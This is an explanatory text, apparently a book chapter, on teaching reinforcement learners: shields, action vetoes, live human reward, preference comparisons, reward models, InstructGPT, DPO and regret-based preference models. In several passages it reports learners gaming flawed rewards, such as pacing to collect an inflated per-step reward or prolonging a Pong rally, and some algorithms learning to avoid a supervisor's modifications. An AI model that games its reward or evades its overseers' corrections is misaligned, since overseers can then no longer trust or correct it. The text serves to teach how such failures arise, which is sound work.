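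But without the penalty, a learner may not learn which actions to avoid. Some safety researchers use a *shield*, which resembles a pruning program but enforces a formal safety rule instead of a person's judgement. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes one version that gives the learner a list of safe actions and another that overrides unsafe choices. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that learners failed to pick up the safety rule when they received no signal about which actions the shield had blocked. Negative updates for the blocked actions significantly reduced violations, provided the shield was strict enough.

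The same program does not always suit every learner. Langlois and Everitt (2021) found in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that when a supervisor changes a learner's actions, some algorithms ignore the changes while others learn to avoid them. Someone who adds a program to block a learner's actions therefore still needs to know which kind of algorithm the learner uses.

Teachers also lose the chance to fit their lessons to what the learner already knows. Suppose a Q-learner's estimate in some cell is 0.5 for going left and zero for going right, its estimates for the next cell are all zero, and the step size is 0.5. A teacher who can see these numbers knows that a single reward for going right must be above 1 to make right the preferred move. One who can't see them might give 0.8, which raises the estimate for right only to 0.4, and not know why the learner still prefers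 left.

Zhang, Bharti and colleagues (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning*, calculated how few steps the best possible teacher would need if it could see all the learner's estimates. With 100 states and ten actions, a teacher that controls states, actions and rewards needs 100 steps in the worst case. If the learner chooses its own actions, the worst case rises to 900. If the teacher must also obey the environment's rules of movement, the number of steps can grow exponentially with the distance to the farthest state, because one random move may send the learner back to the start. A teacher with the same powers that can't see the estimates cannot do better, and will usually do worse.

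The black-box approach works best for vetoes and worst where good teaching depends on what the learner has understood so far. The rule "Don't drive into the lava" depends only on the environment, so a program can enforce it for any learner. Torrey and Taylor's rule of correcting mistakes also fits, since the program receives each action before the environment does. The approach does not suit Clouse's learner, which asks for advice when its Q-values are close together, or any method in which the learner estimates how reliable its teacher is.

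### How this differs from writing a reward

An engineer who writes a reward function must assign a reward to every state the learner might reach, before seeing which ones it does reach. A person using a protocol program can wait and respond to what the learner tries, and can change states and actions as well as rewards. The aim may still be the same. Abel and colleagues define success as earning more of the environment's own reward, which already included the −200 for lava before anyone intervened.

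| Method | What the person supplies | What the learner should maximise |
|---|---|---|
| Written reward | A rule covering every state, before training | The written reward |
| Potential-based shaping | A rating of each state, before or during training | The environment's reward |
| Action pruning | Vetoes during training | The environment's reward, with the remaining actions |
| Live reward | A judgement of each action, during training | The person's judgements |

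In the Atari experiments, the overseers' vetoes also added a requirement that the reward didn't contain. Pong's score doesn't penalise the learner for being at the bottom of the screen, but the overseers could make that area off limits without writing a definition of it. The learner's goal was still the score, however, and in Road Runner the score still favoured dying. The learner received a penalty for the deaths that the blocker stopped and extra points for those it missed. A veto can prevent harm from a badly chosen reward only when the overseer, or the program imitating the overseer, recognises the harm in time.

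The fixed reward disappears only when the person generates the reward live, as in TAMER. A single line of code in a protocol program can either add the person's number to the environment's reward or replace that reward with it. Either way, the learner receives one number per step, and that number doesn't indicate which task it is learning.

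## From live teaching to preference comparisons

A person who rewards a learner live has to watch it practise, which is impossible when the learner needs thousands of hours of play. With preference comparisons, a program fits a reward function to the person's choices, and the learner can then practise with that function without anyone watching.

### Choosing one state over another

Learning from choices is older than learning from clips. In the 1960s, Arthur Samuel's draughts program learned from moves that experts had chosen. Utgoff and Saxena returned to the idea in *Learning a preference predicate* (1987). Utgoff and Clouse compared it with learning from delayed results in *Two Kinds of Training Information for Evaluation Function Learning* (1991), and pointed out that a program choosing its next state only has to rank the options. In the corridor, scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for cells 0 to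 3 would guide the learner as well as the true values of 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

Suppose a program scores each state s with a weighted sum of features, w · F(s). If an expert moves to state C when state B was also available, the weights should satisfy

w · (F(C) − F(B)) > 0

When they don't, the program adjusts them until C scores higher than B. Each choice the expert makes gives one such condition for every state the expert did not choose.

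Utgoff and Clouse tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between three pegs. One program corrected its estimate for each state using its estimates for the states that could follow, much as Q-learning does. Another learned from the choices of an expert, which was a search program that always found the best move. A third did both, but asked the expert only when its latest prediction had been badly wrong.

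| What the program learned from | Weight adjustments with 3, 4 and 5 discs | Questions to the expert with 3, 4 and 5 discs |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed results | 1,308; 10,301; never solved it optimally | None |
| The expert's choices | 5; 9; 11 | 7; 30; 31 |
| Both | 35; 131; 409 | 6; 14; 24 |

Each adjustment helped far more when it was based on the expert's choices, though a flawless expert and a small puzzle made this easy. The combined program needed the fewest questions because it relied on the expert less as its predictions improved. Utgoff and Clouse expected that learning from results could also correct a human expert's mistakes. But the expert still has to know the right move, so this method requires as much of the teacher as action advice does.

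### Judging whole attempts

An engineer may know what a swarm of small robots should achieve without knowing what any single robot should do. The engineer then can't write a reward for one robot or demonstrate its job, but can still tell which of two attempts went better. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) presents a method that learns from such judgements. The robot demonstrates a policy, and the expert ranks it against earlier ones. A program uses the rankings to estimate how good a policy is, and the robot uses that estimate to search for a better policy to demonstrate next.

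The program groups similar sensor and motor readings, so an engineer doesn't have to list useful features. It then describes each attempt by the share of time the robot spent in each group and learns a weight for each group from the rankings.

*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) reduced the number of rankings needed by choosing which attempt to show the person. For each possible attempt, the program estimates how good the preferred attempt would be if the person ranked the new one above the best so far, and if they didn't. It then shows the attempt with the highest expected result.

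They tested the method on Mountain Car and on a simulated cancer treatment, where the policy sets the drug dose and must keep both the tumour and the side effects small. Inverse reinforcement learning, which started from an expert demonstration, found the best policy in two rounds on the cancer task and in about seven on Mountain Car. The new method matched it after about 15 rankings on each task, although each ranking conveys only one bit of information. A program supplied the rankings, so they were free of human error.

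Akrour and colleagues noted that an expert may like or dislike an attempt because of a fragment of it, but one bit of feedback about the whole attempt doesn't identify that fragment. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, had the expert compare short runs of two policies from the same state, so that neither could look better merely because it began closer to the goal. The learner assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind and chooses the questions that should reveal it fastest. This worked on four benchmark problems, again with simulated answers.

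### Clips, a reward model and a policy

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied comparisons to much larger tasks. They fitted a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts a reward for each step, while three processes ran side by side:

1. The learner practises, using ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise the reward model's predictions.
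2. A program takes pairs of clips from this practice, each one to two seconds long. A person says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared.
3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.

The reward model doesn't see any correct rewards, only choices, so it needs a rule that connects the two. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model from 1952, which also underlies chess ratings. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the predicted rewards in the two clips, the probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

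P(1 beats 2) = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)) = σ(R₁ − R₂)

where σ again squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training reduces −log P for the clip that the person chose.

Suppose the predicted totals are R₁ = 2 and R₂ = 1. The model then assigns a 73% probability to the person choosing clip 1. If the person does, the loss is 0.31, and training raises R₁ and lowers R₂ in proportion to 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. If the person chooses clip 2, the loss is 1.31, and training lowers R₁ and raises R₂ in proportion to 0.73, so a less expected answer changes the model more.

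One comparison doesn't show which step made a clip better. But a good movement will appear in many clips, alongside different steps, so the network can learn which steps the preferred clips have in common. TAMER relied on the same averaging across many examples when it spread the credit from a key press over several steps.

Christiano and colleagues also averaged the predictions of three networks, so that one network's errors mattered less. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which kept one careless answer from having too much influence. Finally, they showed people the pairs on which the networks disagreed most, although in some tasks this worked less well than choosing pairs at random.

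The learner never saw the tasks' real rewards, which the experimenters used only to measure its performance.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Usually close to learning from the real reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Clear progress on most games, and as good as or better than learning from the real reward on some |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
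| A two-legged robot running on one leg | 800 | Learned |
| Keeping level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Learned, but changes of scenery confused the learner |

The last three are the most interesting, because it is unclear how an engineer would write a reward for a backflip. Each took about an hour of a person's time. They are also the hardest to assess, because members of the team both made the comparisons and judged the results.

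For most of the other tasks, contractors made the comparisons after reading a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They took three to five seconds per pair, for a total of between half an hour and five hours per task. Each task had only one run with human comparisons, so small differences from the other learners mean little.

Learners trained on human preferences sometimes did better than those trained on the real reward. In the usual version of Enduro, an untrained learner rarely overtakes a car by accident, so it seldom receives a reward. The contractors preferred clips in which the learner was getting closer to overtaking, and the learner trained on their choices beat the same algorithm trained on the score. In Q\*bert, where short clips can be confusing, the learner trained on preferences never got past the first level.

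### What changed from live teaching

Christiano and colleagues say they followed the basic approach of Akrour and colleagues and took the method of asking for comparisons from Wilson and colleagues. They write that TAMER also learns a function from human feedback, but in tasks where a learner can find a good policy fairly quickly. They considered COACH infeasible for Atari because it learns only during episodes in which a person gives feedback.

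"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" scaled up earlier work on learning from comparisons. It used about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues but less than ten times as much human time, because people judged short clips instead of whole attempts.

Because judgements are separate from the learner's steps, comparing clips also avoids TAMER's problem of working out which step a key press refers to. A person can think for five seconds before choosing, and the label still applies to the same clips. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the learner's interactions with its environment, and the reward model supplied rewards for the rest.

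Christiano and colleagues also found clips more useful than single frames. In the robot tasks, a reward model that learned from single frames needed many more comparisons to do equally well. The model learned more from each longer clip, but less per frame. People need a while to understand any situation, so they spend most of their time on a very short clip working out what is happening. The team chose the shortest clip length beyond which viewing time grew in proportion to length.

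The researchers asked people for comparisons instead of scores because people gave comparisons more consistently. In the robot tasks, comparisons also worked much better than scores when a program supplied both without error, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. In the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

However, maximising a learned reward over time brings back a problem that TAMER avoided by considering only the next judgement. Adding the same amount to every step's reward doesn't change the difference between two clips of equal length, so comparisons can't reveal this kind of error. Suppose a reward model for the corridor is correct except that every step earns 0.2 too much. With gamma at 0.9, finishing from cell 3 earns 1.2, while pacing between cells 2 and 3 forever earns 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2. The learner therefore paces, as it did for the teacher who praised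 too generously.

Christiano and colleagues hid the ends of episodes from the learner, mainly because an ending can reveal what the task is. Hiding them also kept the learner from collecting more reward by delaying the end.

### A reply as a single action

Preference comparisons became widely known through language models. For InstructGPT, in 2022, OpenAI first trained a model to imitate answers people had written. People then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the language model to write answers the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the model from the first step. OpenAI used a similar procedure for ChatGPT.

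A conversation has many steps, in which each reply is an action and the user's next message is part of the next state. But Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that the training of InstructGPT, ChatGPT and Llama 2 treated each reply as though nothing came after it, which is the same as setting gamma to 0. The model still writes one token at a time, but in InstructGPT's training it received the reward model's score for the whole reply only at the last token.

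The learner therefore maximises an immediate judgement, as TAMER did, and depends on the person to consider what the reply will lead to. Suppose a user asks for help with a tax form without naming the country. Asking which country doesn't solve the problem, but it makes a correct answer possible. A model trained with gamma at 0 will learn to ask only if the people comparing replies prefer the question to a confident guess.

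*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, leaves out the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It starts from the known solution to the problem that the reinforcement learner was trying to solve. If the learner maximises a reward r(x, y) for reply y to prompt x, with a penalty of strength β for departing from the original model π₀, the best policy is

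π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both replies answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels out, and the probability that y⁺ beats y⁻ is

σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

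The program adjusts the language model itself until this formula fits people's choices. Suppose β is 1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred reply and halved that of the other. The formula then gives the preferred reply an 80% chance of being chosen, up from 50% before training. Jin and colleagues also used this loss when they trained a model on answers it had rewritten after complaints.

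In 2025 and 2026, developers have usually combined preference training with other methods. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the answer, and reinforcement learning uses the result as the reward. Comparisons are more useful for qualities that are hard to check, such as tone and clarity. Often another language model, rather than a person, makes these comparisons. Treating the whole output as one action is less suitable for agents that take dozens of steps with software tools. The learner then has to work out how each step contributed from a judgement of the final result, which is the credit-assignment problem again.

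### What a comparison measures

The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't specify what people are comparing. Christiano and colleagues assumed they compare the total reward in each clip. Suppose clip X shows a step right from cell 0 of the corridor and clip Y shows a step left from cell 1. Neither step earns a reward, so a model based on summed reward predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. But most people who know where the goal is would surely choose X.

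Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge clips by their *regret*, or how far each one departs from the best possible behaviour. A clip's regret is the sum of its steps' advantages under the best policy, with the sign reversed. Clip X has a total advantage of 0 and clip Y has −0.154, so the model gives a probability of σ(0.154), or about 0.54, that people prefer X. The preference is weak only because the reward is small. If the reward in cell 4 were 10 instead of 1, the probability would be 0.82.

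Regret also differs from how good the situation looks at the end. If clip Z shows a step left from cell 3, it ends in cell 2, closer to the goal than clip X does. The regret model still favours X, because the learner in Z moved away from the goal.

COACH also interprets feedback as an advantage, but measures it against the learner's current policy. Regret is measured against the best policy, which stays the same as the learner improves.

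To find out which model fits people better, researchers in the 2022 study taught people on Mechanical Turk a delivery game on a 10 by 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and most moves cost one or two. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had not understood the game, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

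They measured how well each model predicted these answers, using the same loss as in training a reward model. Guessing 50:50 every time gives a loss of 0.69. The summed-reward model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. If everyone had chosen one of the two clips, these losses would mean that the models typically gave the person's choice a probability of 54% and 57%. The regret model was better, but neither predicted individual answers well. This is partly because people could also call two clips equally good, and no model can score below 0.69 on such an answer.

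The game put the regret model at some disadvantage, because the model assumes that people recognise the best route, which was hard to see. But the researchers had explained the rewards and let everyone practise. Someone comparing two clips of an unfamiliar robot may have little idea of the best policy and judge only what is visible.

The two models also differ in what a learner can infer from unlimited data. Under summed reward, a penalty of 1 per step and a bonus of 1 per step lead to the same preferences between clips of equal length, even though a learner with the bonus should avoid the goal forever. Under regret, the preferences differ because the best behaviour differs. Knox and colleagues proved that enough comparisons based on regret always identify a reward function whose best policies are the right ones, and that comparisons based on summed reward sometimes don't.

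The 2023 paper offers an explanation for why methods that assume summed reward work so well even if people's choices reflect regret. The function that the program fits is then an estimate of the best policy's advantages, which the program wrongly uses as a reward. For the corridor, a perfect fit would give 0 for every move to the right and the move's advantage for every move to the left, the same rewards as the best potential-based shaping. The best return from every cell is 0, and the learner can get it by choosing the move with the highest immediate reward, whatever the value of gamma. This would also explain why developers could set gamma to 0 for language models without doing obvious harm.

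The mistake matters when the fit is imperfect. If every number is 0.1 too high, moving left in cell 0 earns −0.073 + 0.1 = 0.027, and a learner that doesn't discount future rewards can collect this forever by staying there. A learner that takes the move with the highest number still goes right in every cell.

Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds with simulated preferences. They compared a learner that maximised the fitted function over time with one that just took the highest-rated action. The two performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs. The researchers had predicted which would do better from whether the learner could gain reward by going round in a loop, and they were right in 73 of those 75 runs. Adding steps after the end that stay in the goal with a reward of 0 brought the fitted numbers closer to the right level but did not remove the problem.

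Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, use regret to learn a policy directly. They assume that the ideal policy is somewhat random and chooses better actions more often. In that case, the advantage of an action is proportional to the logarithm of its probability:

A(s, a) = α log π(a | s)

The number α sets how random the policy is. The program adds up these values over each clip and puts the two sums into the Bradley-Terry formula. It can then adjust the policy to fit people's choices without a reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO does much the same for single replies, while this method also works for clips with many steps, such as a robot's movements.

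### One hidden reward behind every signal

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend the same kind of formula to almost everything a teacher can do. They assume that the teacher has a reward function r in mind and chooses from a set of options C. A rule ψ converts each option into robot behaviour, so that r can score it. The probability of choosing option c is then

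P(c | r) = e^(β r(ψ(c))) / (sum of e^(β r(ψ(c′))) over all options c′ in C)

A higher β means the teacher makes fewer mistakes. When the options are two clips and β is 1, this is the formula for comparisons. For most other signals, the teacher never sees a list of options, so the designer has to decide what the options were.

| Signal | What the teacher could have chosen | The behaviour it stands for |
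|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Either clip | The clip itself |
| Demonstration | Any path | The path itself |
| Push on a robot arm | Any push | The planned path, bent to include the new position |
| Off switch | Pressing it or doing nothing | Stopping here, or carrying on as planned |
| Praise or blame | +1 or −1 | What the learner did, or what the teacher had expected |
| Instruction | Any instruction | All behaviour that fits the instruction |

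Because all the signals concern the same reward, the learner can combine them. Suppose the corridor has an exit at each end, and the learner thinks the teacher is equally likely to want it to use either one. Leaving by the wanted exit is worth 1, everything else is worth 0, and β is 2. The teacher first prefers a clip that ends at the right-hand exit to one that ends at the left-hand exit. A teacher who wants the right-hand exit would make this choice 88% of the time, and one who wants the left-hand exit would make it 12% of the time, so the learner becomes 88% sure that the teacher wants the right-hand exit.

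Now the learner heads left anyway, and the teacher switches it off. A teacher who wants the right exit gets 0 from either stopping the learner or letting it carry on, so has a 50% chance of pressing the switch, while a teacher who wants the left exit has a 12% chance. Although nobody designed the off switch for teaching, the learner now puts the probability that the teacher wants the right exit at 97%.

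Considering what the teacher could have said instead also helps a robot interpret verbal instructions. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a teacher who wanted it to stand still would have said so, so the robot can infer that the teacher wants something else.

The framework can also help the learner decide which signal to request. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative at first, when the learner knew little about the reward, and comparisons were better later for refining it. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2018 method by Ibarz and others that trains the learner on human demonstrations first and then uses comparisons. The method assumes that every demonstration is better than the learner's own clips.

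The main weakness is that the learner may be wrong about which options the teacher was choosing between. If the teacher switches a robot off to answer the phone, the robot will conclude that it was doing something bad. Jeon and colleagues warn of this, and also that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward than a designer could write by hand.

Teachers may also not base their choices on reward at all. Ho and colleagues' experiments with virtual dogs suggest that people use praise largely to communicate. The framework partly accounts for this by interpreting blame as a preference for what the teacher had expected. But the learner can't observe those expectations, and they may rise as it improves.

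Another assumption is that there is a single reward to find. Cobot's users, however, wanted different things and grew bored with what they had once rewarded. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that most systems affect several groups of people and that combining their wishes fairly is an open problem.

The framework is hard to prove wrong because, with a suitable set of options, ψ and β, it could fit nearly any behaviour by a teacher. It is most useful for making a designer's assumptions explicit, and experiments then have to test them. The delivery game was one such test. Summed reward and regret both describe a person who usually picks the better option, but they define "better" differently, and only people's answers could show which definition was closer to how they chose.

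### Moving a reward model to another learner

A reward model takes in a state and an action and returns a number, so any reinforcement learner can train with it. Abel and colleagues' protocol programs similarly work without access to the learner's internals. Akrour and colleagues noted this advantage in 2011. Their estimate depends on what the robot senses and does, not on how its policy works, so a different kind of policy can use it too. DPO and contrastive preference learning lose this advantage because they produce only a trained policy. To teach a new model, a developer has to train it on the comparisons again.

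How well a reward model transfers to a changed environment depends on whether it has learned rewards or advantages. Suppose someone rewires the corridor so that the "left" control moves the learner right. A reward for entering cell 4 is still correct, but a model that has learned advantages still penalises "left" and now drives the learner away from the goal. Knox and colleagues give such changes as one reason to recover a true reward function, even though this is harder.

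A reward model can go out of date even with the same learner in the same environment, because it generalises from the learner's earlier behaviour, and training changes that behaviour. A person using a protocol program can respond to whatever the learner is doing now. When Christiano and colleagues took all the comparisons from the start of training, with a program answering in place of people, the learners did badly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. The early clips showed a beginner missing the ball, so the reward model probably learned that missing was bad but not much about winning.

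The penalty for moving away from the original language model reduces this risk by keeping the learner's replies close to the kind that people compared. It also limits how much the learner can improve. Collecting new comparisons as the behaviour changes avoids that limit, but people then have to keep judging replies throughout training.
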